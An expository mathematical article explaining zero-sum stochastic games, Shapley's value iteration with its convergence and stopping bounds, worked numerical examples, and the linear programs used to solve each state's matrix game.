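# Value iteration for zero-sum stochastic games and its cost in games with many states

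## Zero-sum stochastic games and their equilibria

A zero-sum stochastic game models a contest between two players over many rounds. Each round takes place in one of finitely many states. Both players choose an action at the same time, and their actions determine a payment from one player to the other and the probability of each possible next state. Each player therefore has to weigh the immediate payment against the states an action may lead to. Shapley (1953) introduced the model in *Stochastic Games*, and Solan and Vieille (2015), in *Stochastic games*, describe it as the first general dynamic model of a game. *Strategy Complexity of Reachability in Countable Stochastic 2-Player Games* lists later uses in economics, evolutionary biology and computer science.

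Shapley's proof that zero-sum stochastic games have a solution included a procedure for computing it, now usually called value iteration. The procedure solves a small one-round game at every state and repeats this until the values converge. Each small game is easy to solve, but there is one for every state, and a modest stochastic game can have thousands or millions of states.

### The model

The game has S states, and the maximising player has A actions and the minimising player has B. If the maximiser picks action a and the minimiser picks action b in state s, the minimiser pays the maximiser r(s,a,b). If r(s,a,b) is negative, the maximiser pays the minimiser instead. The next state is s′ with probability p(s′|s,a,b), which depends only on the current state and the two actions.

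Renault (2019), in *A tutorial on Zero-sum Stochastic Games*, describes the order of play. In each round, both players know the current state and choose their actions simultaneously. The actions then become public, the next state is drawn at random, and both players observe it. The only thing hidden from a player is the opponent's action in the current round.

Since play may go on forever, the payoffs need a rule for adding them up. Under discounting, a stream of payoffs r₀, r₁, r₂, … is worth

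r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where the discount factor γ is at least 0 and below 1. If no single payoff is larger than R in size, the total cannot be larger than R/(1−γ), which is 10R for γ = 0.9 and 100R for γ = 0.99. Some authors, Renault among them, multiply the whole sum by 1−γ to bring it back to the scale of one round, and use "discount factor" for 1−γ itself. The games are the same, but the formulas look different.

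In Shapley's paper, as Kalogiannis (2021) restates it in *Shapley's Stochastic Games*, every pair of actions in every state has a positive probability of ending the game, and the players add up their winnings without discounting. If this stopping probability is always 1−γ, play reaches the next round with probability γ, the one after that with probability γ², and so on, so the expected undiscounted sum equals the discounted sum. If the stopping probabilities differ, one can set γ to 1 minus the smallest of them, divide all the probabilities of moving between states by γ, and assign the missing probability to an extra state where all payoffs are 0 forever. The products of γ and the new probabilities equal Shapley's original ones, so the expected totals agree. Raghavan, in *Finite-Step Algorithms for Single-Controller and Perfect Information Stochastic Games*, notes that later work has studied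 the discounted form.

### Matrix games and the minimax theorem

A stochastic game with one state and one round is a matrix game, given by a table of payoffs with a row for each action of the maximiser and a column for each action of the minimiser. *Game Theory, Alive* (Karlin and Peres, 2015) begins with a betting game of this kind. Hider puts either one coin in the left hand or two coins in the right. Chooser names a hand and wins whatever is in it.

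| | Hider: one coin, left | Hider: two coins, right |
|---|---|---|
| **Chooser: left** | 1 | 0 |
| **Chooser: right** | 0 | 2 |

If Chooser commits to one hand, the worst case is 0 either way. If Hider commits to one hiding place, the left hand limits the loss to 1. These guarantees leave a gap between 0 and 1, and no pair of fixed choices is stable. If Chooser picks the hand Hider used, Hider would rather have used the other, and if not, Chooser would rather have switched.

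The players can close the gap by using mixed strategies, which are probability distributions over actions. If Chooser names the left hand with probability x, the expected win is x when the single coin is on the left and 2(1−x) when the two coins are on the right. The smaller of these is largest when they are equal, at x = 2/3, which gives Chooser an expected win of 2/3 whatever Hider does. Similarly, Hider can use the left hand with probability 2/3 and expect to lose 2/3 whatever Chooser does, so the value of the game is 2/3.

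Von Neumann's minimax theorem extends this to every finite table. Let G be the table, x a mixed strategy over its rows, y one over its columns, and G(x,y) the expected payoff. Then there is a number val(G) such that

max over x of min over y of G(x,y) = val(G) = min over y of max over x of G(x,y).

The left side is the most the maximiser can guarantee, and the right side is the least the minimiser can hold the maximiser to. The left side cannot exceed the right, because no player can guarantee more than the opponent can hold them to. The theorem shows that the two sides are equal. A player who uses an optimal mixed strategy therefore loses nothing by announcing it in advance, as long as the actual draw stays secret.

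### Equilibrium as a pair of optimal strategies

A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by deviating alone. In most games this is a weaker condition than optimality, because an equilibrium strategy need only be good against the other strategy in the pair. In zero-sum games the two conditions are equivalent, which can be proved in a few lines.

Suppose that (x*, y*) is an equilibrium with payoff u. The minimiser cannot do better than y* against x*, so x* guarantees the maximiser at least u, and u ≤ val(G). The maximiser cannot do better than x* against y*, so y* holds the maximiser to at most u, and u ≥ val(G). Hence u = val(G), and both strategies are optimal. Conversely, if x* guarantees the maximiser at least val(G) and y* holds the maximiser to at most val(G), then the payoff under (x*, y*) is exactly val(G), and neither player can improve on it by changing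 strategy alone.

It follows that all equilibria of a zero-sum game have the same payoff. Kearns, Mansour and Singh (2013) point out in *Fast Planning in Stochastic Games* that the equilibria are also interchangeable, meaning that the maximiser's strategy from one and the minimiser's strategy from another also form an equilibrium. The players therefore don't need to coordinate, and an algorithm can look for the two strategies separately. By the same reasoning, in an ε-equilibrium, where neither player can gain more than ε by deviating, the payoff is within ε of the value and each strategy guarantees its player the value to within 2ε.

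An optimal strategy here maximizes a player's guaranteed average payoff, but another strategy may win more against a particular opponent. Against a Hider who always uses the left hand, Chooser's optimal mixture wins only 2/3 on average, while naming the left hand every time would win 1.

### Shapley's theorem

The argument about equilibria applies to any zero-sum game that has a value and optimal strategies, however many rounds it lasts. Whether a stochastic game has them is less obvious, because its strategies are far more complicated. In general, a strategy assigns a mixed action to every history, meaning every possible record of states and actions so far. With 10 states and 3 actions for each player, there can be 90⁴ histories, about 66 million, by the start of the fifth round from a known starting state. Raghavan observes in *Zero-Sum Two-Person Games* that a game that ends after finitely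 many moves could in theory be treated as a single choice among "master plans". In a stochastic game these plans are infinitely long, and there are too many possible plans even for round five alone to list.

Shapley proved that all this detail is unnecessary. Every discounted zero-sum stochastic game has a value v(s) from each starting state s, and both players have optimal stationary strategies, meaning strategies that prescribe one mixed action for each state regardless of how play got there. The values are the only solution of the S equations

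v(s) = val( r(s,a,b) + γ Σ p(s′|s,a,b) v(s′) ),

with the sum running over all next states s′. The expression inside the brackets is a matrix game with A rows and B columns. Each entry adds to the immediate payoff the continuation value, which is what the next state is worth on average after discounting. As *Ordered field property for zero-sum stochastic games* (2017) sets out, optimal strategies for these S matrix games, put together, form an optimal pair for the whole stochastic game.

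Neither player gains from remembering earlier rounds. Suppose the maximiser plays an optimal strategy of the matrix game in each state. Then, whatever the minimiser does, the expected payoff of the current round plus γ times the value of the next state is at least v(s). Applying this inequality repeatedly shows that the discounted payoffs from the first n rounds, plus γⁿ times the value of the state then reached, also total at least v(s) in expectation. The last term goes to zero as n grows, so the expected payoffs alone come to at least v(s), even if the minimiser remembers all past play. By the same argument, the minimiser can keep the expected total to at most v(s), so v(s) is the value. The equations have exactly one solution because of the same contraction property that makes value iteration converge. *A formula for the value of a stochastic game* (2018) notes that it also makes no difference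 in a discounted game whether the players can observe each other's past actions.

A small example from Raghavan's account of finite-step algorithms shows the equations at work. In state 1 each player has two actions. If both pick their first, the maximiser receives 3; if both pick their second, 1. In either case play stays in state 1. If the choices differ, the payoff is 0 and play moves to state 2, where nothing more happens. The discount factor is 0.5. Clearly v(2) = 0. Writing v for v(1), the matrix game in state 1 has 3 + v/2 and 1 + v/2 on its diagonal and 0 elsewhere. The value of such a table is the product of the two diagonal entries divided by their sum, so

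v = (3 + v/2)(1 + v/2) / (4 + v),

which gives v = (2√13 − 4)/3, or about 1.07. In a single round with the same payoffs the value would be 0.75 and the maximiser would use the first row a quarter of the time. In the stochastic game that share rises to about 30 percent, because the prospect of further play adds the same amount to both kinds of match and makes them more nearly equal.

We therefore need to find S values and S pairs of mixed strategies. For 10 states and 3 actions per player, that is 10 values and 20 distributions over three actions. However, the equations are linked, since the value of each state may depend on the values of all the others, and trying out candidates is still infeasible when there are many states. Deng, Li and colleagues (2022) note in *On the complexity of computing Markov perfect equilibrium in general-sum stochastic games* that even without randomising, one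 player has A to the power S stationary strategies.

Small errors in the matrix games also add up over the rounds. If a player's strategy falls short of optimal by at most ε in each of the S matrix games, with the true values as continuation values, *Discounted Stochastic Games* bounds the shortfall in the whole game by ε/(1−γ). At γ = 0.99, an error of 0.01 in every state can lead to a shortfall of as much as 1.

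### Neighbouring models

A stochastic game with one state is a matrix game that the players repeat forever. The equation becomes v = val(r) + γv, so the value is val(r)/(1−γ), and each player can play optimally by using their optimal one-round mixture in every round. For example, the repeated game between Chooser and Hider with γ = 0.9 has value 20/3. If γ = 0, future rewards don't count, and a game with S states becomes S unrelated matrix games.

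If the minimiser has only one action in every state, the game is a Markov decision process, the standard model of one agent acting in a random environment. Each matrix game then has a single column, and its value is the largest entry. The agent therefore has no reason to randomise, and Neyman, in *From Markov Chains to Stochastic Games*, gives the classical proof that some fixed choice of action in each state is optimal from every starting point. Neyman also notes that a player whose opponents have committed to stationary strategies faces a Markov decision process. To find out how much a proposed strategy guarantees, one can therefore fix it and solve the opponent's one-player problem. Turn-based games, in which only one player has a choice at each state, are more general than Markov decision processes but less general than stochastic games.

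Much less of this holds in general-sum games, where one player's gain need not be the other's loss. For example, two people may want to meet at one of two cafés, with each preferring a different one. Meeting at either café is an equilibrium, but the two equilibria have different payoffs, and if each person follows a different one they miss each other. A state with such a game in it has no single value to carry back to the states before it. Equilibria still exist in discounted general-sum games, and *Robust Optimization in Stochastic Games* (2026) credits Fink and Takahashi with independently extending Shapley's existence result to them in 1964. However, Kearns and colleagues found a game in which discounted value iteration produces, infinitely often, strategies that are not even an approximate equilibrium, whatever fixed rule is used to choose among the equilibria at each state. Deng and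 colleagues proved that finding an approximate stationary equilibrium is complete for PPAD, a class of problems that always have a solution but for which a fast general algorithm seems unlikely.

### Flat games

The equations above assume the game is given as a list of states, numbered from 1 to S, with a table of payoffs and a table of transition probabilities. This form is flat, meaning that it makes no use of any parts, layers or repeated structure the game has.

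In a chase on a board of 10 by 10 squares, each player has four moves, a move sometimes slips to a neighbouring square, and the pursuer scores whenever the two share a square. A state is a pair of positions, so the game has 100 × 100 = 10,000 states. A flat transition table has an entry for every combination of state, pair of moves and next state, which makes 1.6 billion entries, nearly all of them 0. Because each player's position changes only with that player's own moves, a structured description can hold the same information in two separate tables of 100 × 4 × 100 = 40,000 entries each. Adding a lamp that switches on and off at random and changes the score doubles the number of states and makes the flat table four times as large, while the structured description needs only four more transition probabilities and a second scoring rule.

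Both descriptions define the same game, with the same values and equilibria. Games whose state splits into separate components, as here, are called product games and are the subject of *Communicating Zero-Sum Product Stochastic Games* (2017). *PRISM-games*, a paper on a tool for analysing stochastic games, distinguishes the underlying model, a set of states with a transition function, from the way a user specifies it. Shapley's procedure works on the underlying model, so for the chase it has to solve 10,000 matrix games in every round of computation, or 20,000 with a lamp.

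## Shapley's value iteration, step by step

Value iteration solves Shapley's equations by repeated substitution. It starts with a guess for the values, puts the guess into the right-hand side, and uses the result as the next guess.

### The procedure

Let v be a list of S numbers, one estimate for each state. Any starting list will do, and zeros are the usual choice. A sweep does the following in every state s:

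1. Build a table with A rows and B columns, whose entry for actions a and b is r(s,a,b) + γ Σ p(s′|s,a,b) v(s′).
2. Compute the value of this matrix game, usually by solving a linear program.
3. Record that value as the new estimate for s.

Once every state has a new estimate, the new list replaces the old one and the next sweep begins. All the continuation values in a sweep come from the old list, so the order of the states doesn't matter, and separate processors could work on them at the same time.

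The Shapley operator T maps the list v to a new list Tv. Sorin, in *Classification and Basic Tools*, interprets Tv(s) as the value of a game in which the players play one round from state s and the maximiser then receives an extra payment, set by v, that depends on the state they reach. For a Markov decision process, T is called the Bellman operator.

The same interpretation applies to the list produced by each sweep. Starting from zeros, the first sweep produces the values of the game that stops after one round, the second those of the game that stops after two, and so on. Kalogiannis uses these shortened games to connect Shapley's iteration with the infinite game. The computation runs backwards in time, so the tables of the last sweep belong to the first round of play. An optimal player of a shortened game may need different mixtures in the same state depending on how many rounds are left,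 but one mixture per state is enough in the infinite game.

### Why the values converge

In the proof, the distance between two lists v and w, written ‖v − w‖, is their largest difference in any one state. The proof that a sweep always brings two lists closer together needs one fact about matrix games.

If two tables G and H have the same shape and each entry of G is within d of the matching entry of H, then their values differ by at most d. Let the maximiser use in G a mixed strategy that is optimal in H. Against every column, the expected payoff in G is at least the expected payoff in H minus d, so val(G) ≥ val(H) − d. Swapping G and H gives val(H) ≥ val(G) − d. Sorin obtains the same result from two simpler properties: raising entries never lowers the value, and adding a constant to every entry adds that constant to the value.

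Now compare the tables that a sweep builds in state s from v and from w. The immediate payoffs are the same in both. Each pair of matching entries therefore differs by γ Σ p(s′|s,a,b) (v(s′) − w(s′)), which is γ times a weighted average of the differences between the lists. An average cannot exceed the largest difference, so no entry differs by more than γ‖v − w‖. By the fact about matrix games, neither do the values, and

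‖Tv − Tw‖ ≤ γ‖v − w‖.

A map with this property is a contraction. If v₀ is the starting list and v_k is the list after k sweeps, each sweep changes the list by at most γ times as much as the sweep before, so the changes after the first k sweeps add up to at most γᵏ‖v₁ − v₀‖/(1−γ). This bound goes to zero as k grows, so the lists converge to a limit v*. Another sweep leaves v* unchanged, so v* satisfies Shapley's equations and contains the values of the stochastic game. No other list w can satisfy them, because Tw = w would imply ‖v* − w‖ = ‖Tv* − Tw‖ ≤ γ‖v* − w‖, which is possible only if w = v*.

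In Shapley's original model with stopping probabilities, the factor is 1 − s, where s is the smallest probability that the game ends in any round. The proof also holds for more general models. Feng and Guo (2026), in *Discrete-Time Zero-Sum Markov Games with Control, Stopping, and State-Dependent Discounting*, let the discount factor vary from state to state and let either player end the game for a payoff that depends on the state. Each sweep then compares the value of each matrix game with the two stopping payoffs and replaces it with one of them if a player would rather stop. This extra step cannot move two estimates further apart, so with bounded payoffs, each sweep still multiplies the distance between two lists by at most the largest discount factor in any state.

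A sweep also preserves order, meaning that if no entry of v exceeds the matching entry of w, then no entry of Tv exceeds the matching entry of Tw. So if the first sweep lowers no estimate, no later sweep does either, and the estimates never exceed the true values. Feng and Guo start from the payoffs that the maximiser would collect by stopping at once, which gives such a rising sequence. For games without stopping, starting from −R/(1−γ) in every state also gives a rising sequence, where R is the largest absolute payoff. Starting from R/(1−γ) gives a falling sequence. Running both sequences bounds the true values from below and above, but doubles the computation.

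### How many sweeps are needed

Since Tv* = v*, each sweep reduces the distance to the true values by at least a factor of γ, and

‖v_k − v*‖ ≤ γᵏ‖v₀ − v*‖.

No value can exceed R/(1−γ) in size, so a start from zeros has an initial error of at most R/(1−γ). To bring the error down to δ, it is enough that γᵏR/(1−γ) ≤ δ, or

k ≥ ln( R / ((1−γ)δ) ) / ln(1/γ).

For γ near 1, ln(1/γ) is close to 1−γ, so the number of sweeps grows roughly like 1/(1−γ) times a logarithm. The table gives the number of sweeps when payoffs are at most 1 in absolute value and all values start at zero. The last column uses a bound for strategies that is given later.

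| γ | Sweeps for values within 0.01 | Sweeps for a 0.01-equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8 | 8 |
| 0.9 | 66 | 72 |
| 0.99 | 917 | 985 |
| 0.999 | 11,508 | 12,199 |

The number of sweeps depends more on the discount factor γ than on the accuracy required. One more correct decimal digit takes about 22 extra sweeps at γ = 0.9 and about 229 at γ = 0.99, whereas moving from γ = 0.9 to γ = 0.99 multiplies the total by 14. The numbers of states and actions determine how much computation each sweep takes, but they do not appear in the formula, so a game with a million states needs no more sweeps to meet this bound than a game with two.

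The bound is also the best possible in general. In a game with one state and a payoff of R in every round, the estimate after k sweeps from zero is R(1−γᵏ)/(1−γ), and the error is exactly γᵏR/(1−γ). Value iteration can converge much faster on other games, for instance when play soon reaches states where there are no further payoffs, so fixing the number of sweeps in advance would waste computation on them.

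### When to stop

A better rule looks at how much the estimates are still moving. The residual of a list v is ‖Tv − v‖, the largest change that one more sweep makes. By the triangle inequality and the contraction property,

‖v − v*‖ ≤ ‖v − Tv‖ + ‖Tv − Tv*‖ ≤ ‖Tv − v‖ + γ‖v − v*‖,

and rearranging gives

‖v − v*‖ ≤ ‖Tv − v‖ / (1−γ).

Measuring the residual requires computing Tv, which is a better estimate than v. Its error is at most γ times the error of v, so it is at most γ/(1−γ) times the residual. To get values within δ, one can therefore stop as soon as a sweep changes no estimate by more than δ(1−γ)/γ, and keep the new list. Feng and Guo use this rule, with the largest discount factor in place of γ. The test must eventually succeed because each sweep multiplies the residual by at most γ. It is also not excessively strict, since the residual is at most 1+γ times the true error of v.

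The factor 1/(1−γ) is easy to forget. Suppose a game has one state and a payoff of 1 in every round, γ = 0.99, and a programmer stops as soon as a sweep changes the estimate by less than 0.01. Starting from zero, this takes 460 sweeps. The value of the game is 100, and the estimate is still too low by 0.98, almost a hundred times the last change. Each sweep adds the discounted payoff of one more distant round, and the many small payoffs not yet added make up the difference.

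### Reading off the strategies

To obtain stationary strategies from a list of values v, one solves the matrix game at each state with v as the continuation values and assigns each player an optimal mixed strategy there. The sweep that computes Tv solves the same matrix games, and a linear program normally gives optimal mixed strategies along with the value, so the last sweep can supply the residual, the final values and the strategies. The mixed strategies from earlier sweeps are not needed because, as Raghavan remarks, Shapley's algorithm does not use them from one sweep to the next.

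If v were exactly v*, the resulting pair would be an exact equilibrium. Badger, Huang and Petrik (2026), in *Convergence of Fast Policy Iteration in Markov Games and Robust MDPs*, give a bound for any other list. If the mixtures are optimal in the matrix games built from v, then they form an ε-equilibrium of the stochastic game with

ε = 2γ/(1−γ) × ‖Tv − v‖.

They note that two earlier works have looser bounds. The proof applies the error bound for Tv several times. Let ρ be the residual of v, and call the two strategies x and y. If the maximiser commits to x, the minimiser faces a one-player problem, to which value iteration also applies. In each state, a sweep picks the column with the lowest expected payoff against x. Since x is optimal in the tables built from v, the first sweep from v gives Tv. The residual of v in the one-player problem is therefore also ρ. The true solution of that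 problem is the payoff x guarantees, and by the error bound it lies within γρ/(1−γ) of Tv.

The same reasoning applies to the most that the maximiser can win against y and to the payoff when the players use x and y. All three numbers lie within γρ/(1−γ) of Tv, so no two of them differ by more than 2γρ/(1−γ). The most that either player can gain by deviating is the difference between two of them, which proves the bound. The value of the game is also within γρ/(1−γ) of Tv, so each strategy guarantees its player the value to within ε. An arbitrary ε-equilibrium guarantees it only to within 2ε.

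When the iteration starts from zeros, the residual after k sweeps is at most γᵏR, so the strategies read from v_k form an ε-equilibrium once 2γᵏ⁺¹R/(1−γ) ≤ ε. This condition gives the last column of the table above. Reading the strategies from v_k requires solving the matrix games of the next sweep, so the full computation takes one more round of matrix games than the column shows.

In practice, a numerical solver computes each matrix game's value with an error of up to η. These errors accumulate from sweep to sweep, and the estimates may never get closer than about η/(1−γ) to the true values. Badger and colleagues add η to the measured residual before applying the stopping test. To guarantee that the test succeeds, their analysis requires η to be less than ε(1−γ)²/(2γ(3+γ)). For a 0.01-equilibrium, this limit is about 0.000014 at γ = 0.9 and about 0.00000013 at γ = 0.99.

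### Accurate values and good strategies

Value estimates that are nearly right can still lead to a poor strategy. For example, in a game with γ = 0.99 where only the maximiser has a choice, the maximiser can stay in the first state and pay 0.019 each round, or leave for free to a second state where all later payoffs are 0. Leaving is best, so both states have value 0. If the estimates are 0.01 for the first state and −0.01 for the second, staying appears to be worth −0.019 + 0.0099 = −0.0091, while leaving appears to be worth −0.0099. A maximiser who relies on these estimates therefore stays forever and pays a discounted total of 1.9, even though each estimate is off by only 0.01.

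The small error causes such a large loss because the player repeats the same mistake in every round. Here one more sweep corrects the mistake. The estimates become −0.0091 and −0.0099, which are barely closer to 0 but no longer differ enough to make staying look attractive. The residual of the original estimates was 0.0191, nearly twice their actual error, and the bound of Badger and colleagues gives a maximum loss of about 3.8.

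Good strategies can also come from very inaccurate values. Adding the same number c to every estimate adds γc to every entry of every table. This changes the values of the matrix games but not their optimal mixtures, which depend only on the differences between the states' values. In the repeated game between Chooser and Hider with γ = 0.9, the first sweep from zero already finds the optimal mixture of two thirds and one third, although the estimated value is 2/3 and the true value is 20/3. The residual test cannot detect that the strategies are already optimal, so it would require dozens more sweeps.

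Raghavan reports tests from Breton's doctoral thesis on random games with 15 states and 15 actions in each state. Shapley's algorithm was better than a method by Hoffman and Karp at finding nearly optimal strategies, but worse at finding accurate values. Their method fixes the minimiser's strategy after each round of matrix games and solves the maximiser's remaining one-player problem exactly. A likely reason is that solving this problem exactly removes errors common to all states, which value iteration removes most slowly and which affect strategies least.

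The stopping rule also depends on whether the aim is to approximate the values or to find a near-equilibrium. Feng and Guo apply their method to a contract between a client and a service provider, where the state is the number of unfinished tasks. This number is unbounded, but from seven tasks upwards both sides have the same termination payment, which fixes the value, so each sweep only has to compute states 0 to 6. The discount factors stay below 0.92. To get values within 0.01, iteration must continue until a sweep changes no estimate by more than about 0.0009. For a 0.01-equilibrium, their rule lowers this limit to about 0.00001. The rule has to cover the players' decisions about when to end the contract as well as their actions, and their proof shows that the resulting strategies lose less than half of the error allowed.

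*Game Petri Nets* (Zhu, 2026) proves an exact test for networks of linked games: a stationary pair of strategies is an equilibrium if and only if it is an equilibrium in every local game, with continuation values computed from the pair itself. Strategies from value iteration are instead in equilibrium in the tables built from v, which only approximates the payoffs those strategies would produce.

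### An example with two states

Raghavan's two-state example, with γ = 0.5, shows the method at work. State 2 is worth 0, so only the estimate v for state 1 changes from sweep to sweep. The matrix game there is

| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Row 1** | 3 + 0.5v | 0 |
| **Row 2** | 0 | 1 + 0.5v |

As before, its value is (3 + 0.5v)(1 + 0.5v)/(4 + v). The maximiser's optimal strategy is to play row 1 with probability (1 + 0.5v)/(4 + v), and the minimiser's is to play column 1 with the same probability. Starting from v = 0, the first sweep gives 3/4. The second uses the table with 3.375 and 1.375 on its diagonal and gives 297/304, or about 0.977. The third gives about 1.043.

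The next table shows the first six sweeps. For each sweep, the last two columns give the least the maximiser can win if they use their strategy from that sweep forever, and the most the minimiser can lose if they use theirs forever.

| Sweep | New estimate | Change | Share of row 1 | Maximiser wins at least | Minimiser loses at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7500 | 0.7500 | 25.0% | 0.8571 | 1.2000 |
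| 2 | 0.9770 | 0.2270 | 28.9% | 1.0154 | 1.1020 |
| 3 | 1.0433 | 0.0663 | 29.9% | 1.0550 | 1.0791 |
| 4 | 1.0625 | 0.0192 | 30.2% | 1.0660 | 1.0729 |
| 5 | 1.0681 | 0.0056 | 30.2% | 1.0691 | 1.0711 |
| 6 | 1.0697 | 0.0016 | 30.3% | 1.0700 | 1.0706 |

The estimates converge to the known value, (2√13 − 4)/3 or about 1.0704, and the share of row 1 converges to (√13 − 3)/2, or about 30.3 percent. Because the estimates rise towards the value, the maximiser's strategy from each sweep guarantees at least that sweep's estimate. After two sweeps, the estimate is 0.977 and the maximiser's strategy guarantees 1.015.

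Suppose we want the value to within 0.01. The largest payoff is 3, so the initial error is at most 6, and the formula for the number of sweeps gives 10. With the stopping test, 5 are enough. At γ = 0.5 the factor γ/(1−γ) is 1, so the error of each new estimate is at most the last change, which is 0.0192 after four sweeps and 0.0056 after five. The true errors are 0.0078 and 0.0023, so the fourth estimate was already accurate enough, but the test's error bound was still above 0.01.

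Guaranteeing a 0.01-equilibrium takes one more sweep. With γ = 0.5, the bound for strategies is twice the last change. This bound is 0.011 in the fifth sweep and 0.003 in the sixth. It is again looser than necessary, because the last two columns are 0.002 apart in the fifth sweep and neither player could gain more than that by deviating.

Each sweep reduces the error to about 29 percent of its previous size, compared with 50 percent in the general bound. Under optimal play, the two players' choices match with probability 0.303² + 0.697², or about 0.58. Otherwise play moves to state 2 and no further payoffs follow. Each sweep therefore multiplies an error in the estimate for state 1 by about 0.5 × 0.58 = 0.29. The general bound is looser because it must also hold for games in which play never reaches a state with no further payoffs.

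Starting from above works equally well. With starting values of 6 in state 1 and 0 in state 2, the first three sweeps give 2.4, 1.444 and 1.177. The value therefore lies between the third estimates from below and above, 1.043 and 1.177, and this bound doesn't require the factor 1/(1−γ).

The numbers that define this game are all rational, but its value and optimal mixtures are irrational because v appears on both sides of Shapley's equation, which here becomes the quadratic 3v² + 8v − 12 = 0. A single matrix game with rational entries always has a rational value, so if value iteration starts from a rational number, every sweep produces another rational number, such as 297/304. The iterates can therefore come as close to the game's value as we like but never reach it. For the same reason, no method that uses only a finite number of additions, subtractions, multiplications and divisions can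 solve every discounted stochastic game exactly.

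## The linear program solved at each state

Each sweep of value iteration computes the value of a matrix game at every state. The minimax theorem guarantees that this value exists, but defines it by optimising over infinitely many mixed strategies. A linear program can compute the value by maximising or minimising a linear function of finitely many variables under finitely many linear constraints.

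### From the maximiser's problem to a linear program

Let G be the table at one state, with entry g(a,b) in row a and column b. The maximiser wants a mixed strategy x whose worst expected payoff, over all mixed replies, is as high as possible. Against a mixed reply, the expected payoff is a weighted average of the payoffs against the single columns. An average cannot be lower than the smallest number in it, so some single column is always at least as bad for the maximiser as any mixture. Von Stengel (2022), in *Zero-Sum Games and Linear Programming Duality*, makes the same argument for both players. The strategy x therefore guarantees a payoff z exactly when it earns at least z against each of the B columns, and the best guarantee is the solution of this program:

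maximise z
subject to Σ x(a) g(a,b) ≥ z for every column b,
Σ x(a) = 1, and x(a) ≥ 0 for every row a,

with the sums running over the rows. The unknowns are the A probabilities and the number z.

Adding a constant to every entry does not change the optimal strategies, so one can first make all entries positive. Then z is also positive, and dividing the column constraints by it gives Σ p(a) g(a,b) ≥ 1, where p(a) = x(a)/z. The p(a) add up to 1/z, so maximizing z means minimizing their sum. Badger and colleagues shift the table so that its smallest entry is 1, then use this form, which has A variables and A+B inequalities. Dividing the solution p by its sum gives the mixed strategy x.

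### The minimiser's strategy from the same calculation

In the matching program, the minimiser chooses a mixed strategy y and a number w to minimise w subject to Σ y(b) g(a,b) ≤ w for every row a. If x and z satisfy the first program and y and w satisfy the second, then averaging the column inequalities with weights y gives z ≤ G(x,y), and averaging the row inequalities with weights x gives G(x,y) ≤ w. Hence z ≤ w, so any feasible w is an upper bound on the payoff the maximiser can guarantee, and any feasible z is a lower bound on the payoff to which the minimiser can hold the maximiser.

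The two programs are duals of each other, so each has one variable for every constraint of the other. The duality theorem of linear programming states that the best z and the best w are equal whenever both programs have feasible solutions. Both programs always have them here, because any mixed strategy is feasible with a suitable z or w, and the resulting equality proves the minimax theorem.

A solver that finds the best x also produces a number for each column inequality, called its dual variable. These numbers form an optimal y, so one solve per state gives both players' strategies. Kumar, Guan and Tsiotras (2026), in *Offline Nash Solvers Meet Online Tree Search in Multi-Agent Games on Graphs*, point out that the evading team's strategy can be read directly from the dual variables of the pursuers' program. A column's dual variable also measures how fast the value would rise if all payoffs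 in that column rose together. If a column's expected payoff against x is above z, a small rise in its payoffs does not change the value, and the minimiser gives that column probability 0.

Linear programs can also be reduced to matrix games. Von Neumann conjectured in 1947 that duality was equivalent to his minimax theorem, but Dantzig's standard derivation of duality from the theorem left a gap. Von Stengel closes this gap and constructs, for any linear program, a matrix game whose optimal strategies for the maximiser either solve the program or show that it has no solution. A much faster method for arbitrary matrix games would therefore also solve arbitrary linear programs much faster. Shortcuts have to use special features of a table, such as its small size.

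### A table with three rows and two columns

The following table is small enough to solve by hand.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Row 1** | 4 | 0 |
| **Row 2** | 2 | 3 |
| **Row 3** | 0 | 4 |

We begin with the minimiser because its strategy is a single number, the probability y of column 1. The expected payoff is 4y in row 1, 3 − y in row 2, and 4 − 4y in row 3. The minimiser chooses y to make the largest of these as small as possible. Row 3 has the largest payoff up to y = 1/3, row 2 from there to y = 3/5, and row 1 beyond that. The payoffs in rows 3 and 2 fall as y increases and the payoff in row 1 rises, so the minimum is at y = 3/5, where rows 1 and 2 both give 2.4.

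Row 3 yields only 1.6 at that point, so the maximiser leaves it out. If the maximiser plays row 1 with probability x and row 2 otherwise, the expected payoff is 2 + 2x against column 1 and 3 − 3x against column 2. Both equal 2.4 at x = 1/5. The maximiser can guarantee 2.4 and the minimiser can hold the maximiser to 2.4, so both strategies are optimal.

Some optimal solution always lies at a corner of the region that the constraints allow, where A+1 independent constraints hold with equality. *Exact Algorithms for Solving Stochastic Games* (Hansen, Koucký and colleagues, 2012) uses this fact. In the example's solution, the constraints that hold with equality are the two column constraints, the requirement that the probabilities add up to 1, and x(3) = 0. At most B of the equalities can come from columns, so the maximiser always has an optimal strategy that uses at most B actions, however many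 rows the table has.

Shapley and Snow described these corners in 1950. Each corner of the set of optimal strategy pairs comes from a square part of the table, as *Shapley-Snow kernels, multiparameter eigenvalue problems and stochastic games* (2018) explains. Here that part is rows 1 and 2 with both columns. If the value is not 0, some such part has an inverse, and the value is 1 divided by the sum of the inverse's entries, a formula given in *Ordered field property for zero-sum stochastic games*. One could try every square part, but a 10-by-10 table has 184,755 of them, and a solver finds a suitable one after examining very few.

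### The formula for two actions each

For a table with a and b in its first row and c and d in its second, there is no need for a solver. If no pair of fixed choices is stable, then the value is

(ad − bc) / (a + d − b − c).

The maximiser plays row 1 with probability (d − c)/(a + d − b − c), and the minimiser plays column 1 with probability (d − b)/(a + d − b − c). Each player's probabilities make the opponent's two actions equally good. Rows 1 and 2 of the example have a = 4, b = 0, c = 2 and d = 3, so the value is 12/5 and the probabilities are 1/5 and 3/5, as before.

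A program that uses the formula must first rule out a pure solution. If the first row of the matrix is 4 and 3 and the second is 2 and 0, the maximiser should always play row 1, the minimiser should always play column 2, and the value is 3. The formula instead gives a value of 6, which is more than any entry, and a probability of 2 for row 1.

### Saddle points and dominated actions

A pure solution corresponds to a saddle point, which Harvard's *Game Theory and Linear Programming* (2005) defines as an entry that is the smallest in its row and the largest in its column. A saddle point exists if the largest of the row minima equals the smallest of the column maxima. That number is then the value of the game, and the row with the largest minimum and the column with the smallest maximum are optimal pure strategies. This check takes roughly 2AB comparisons. In the three-row example the two numbers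 are 2 and 4, so there is no saddle point and the value lies between them.

How often the test succeeds depends on the game. If the entries are independent random draws from the same continuous distribution, the chance of a saddle point is A!B!/(A+B−1)!. This is 2/3 when each player has two actions, 3/10 when each has three, and about 1 in 9,000 when each has ten. Entries in real games are not random, and many games have states where one player has only one sensible choice.

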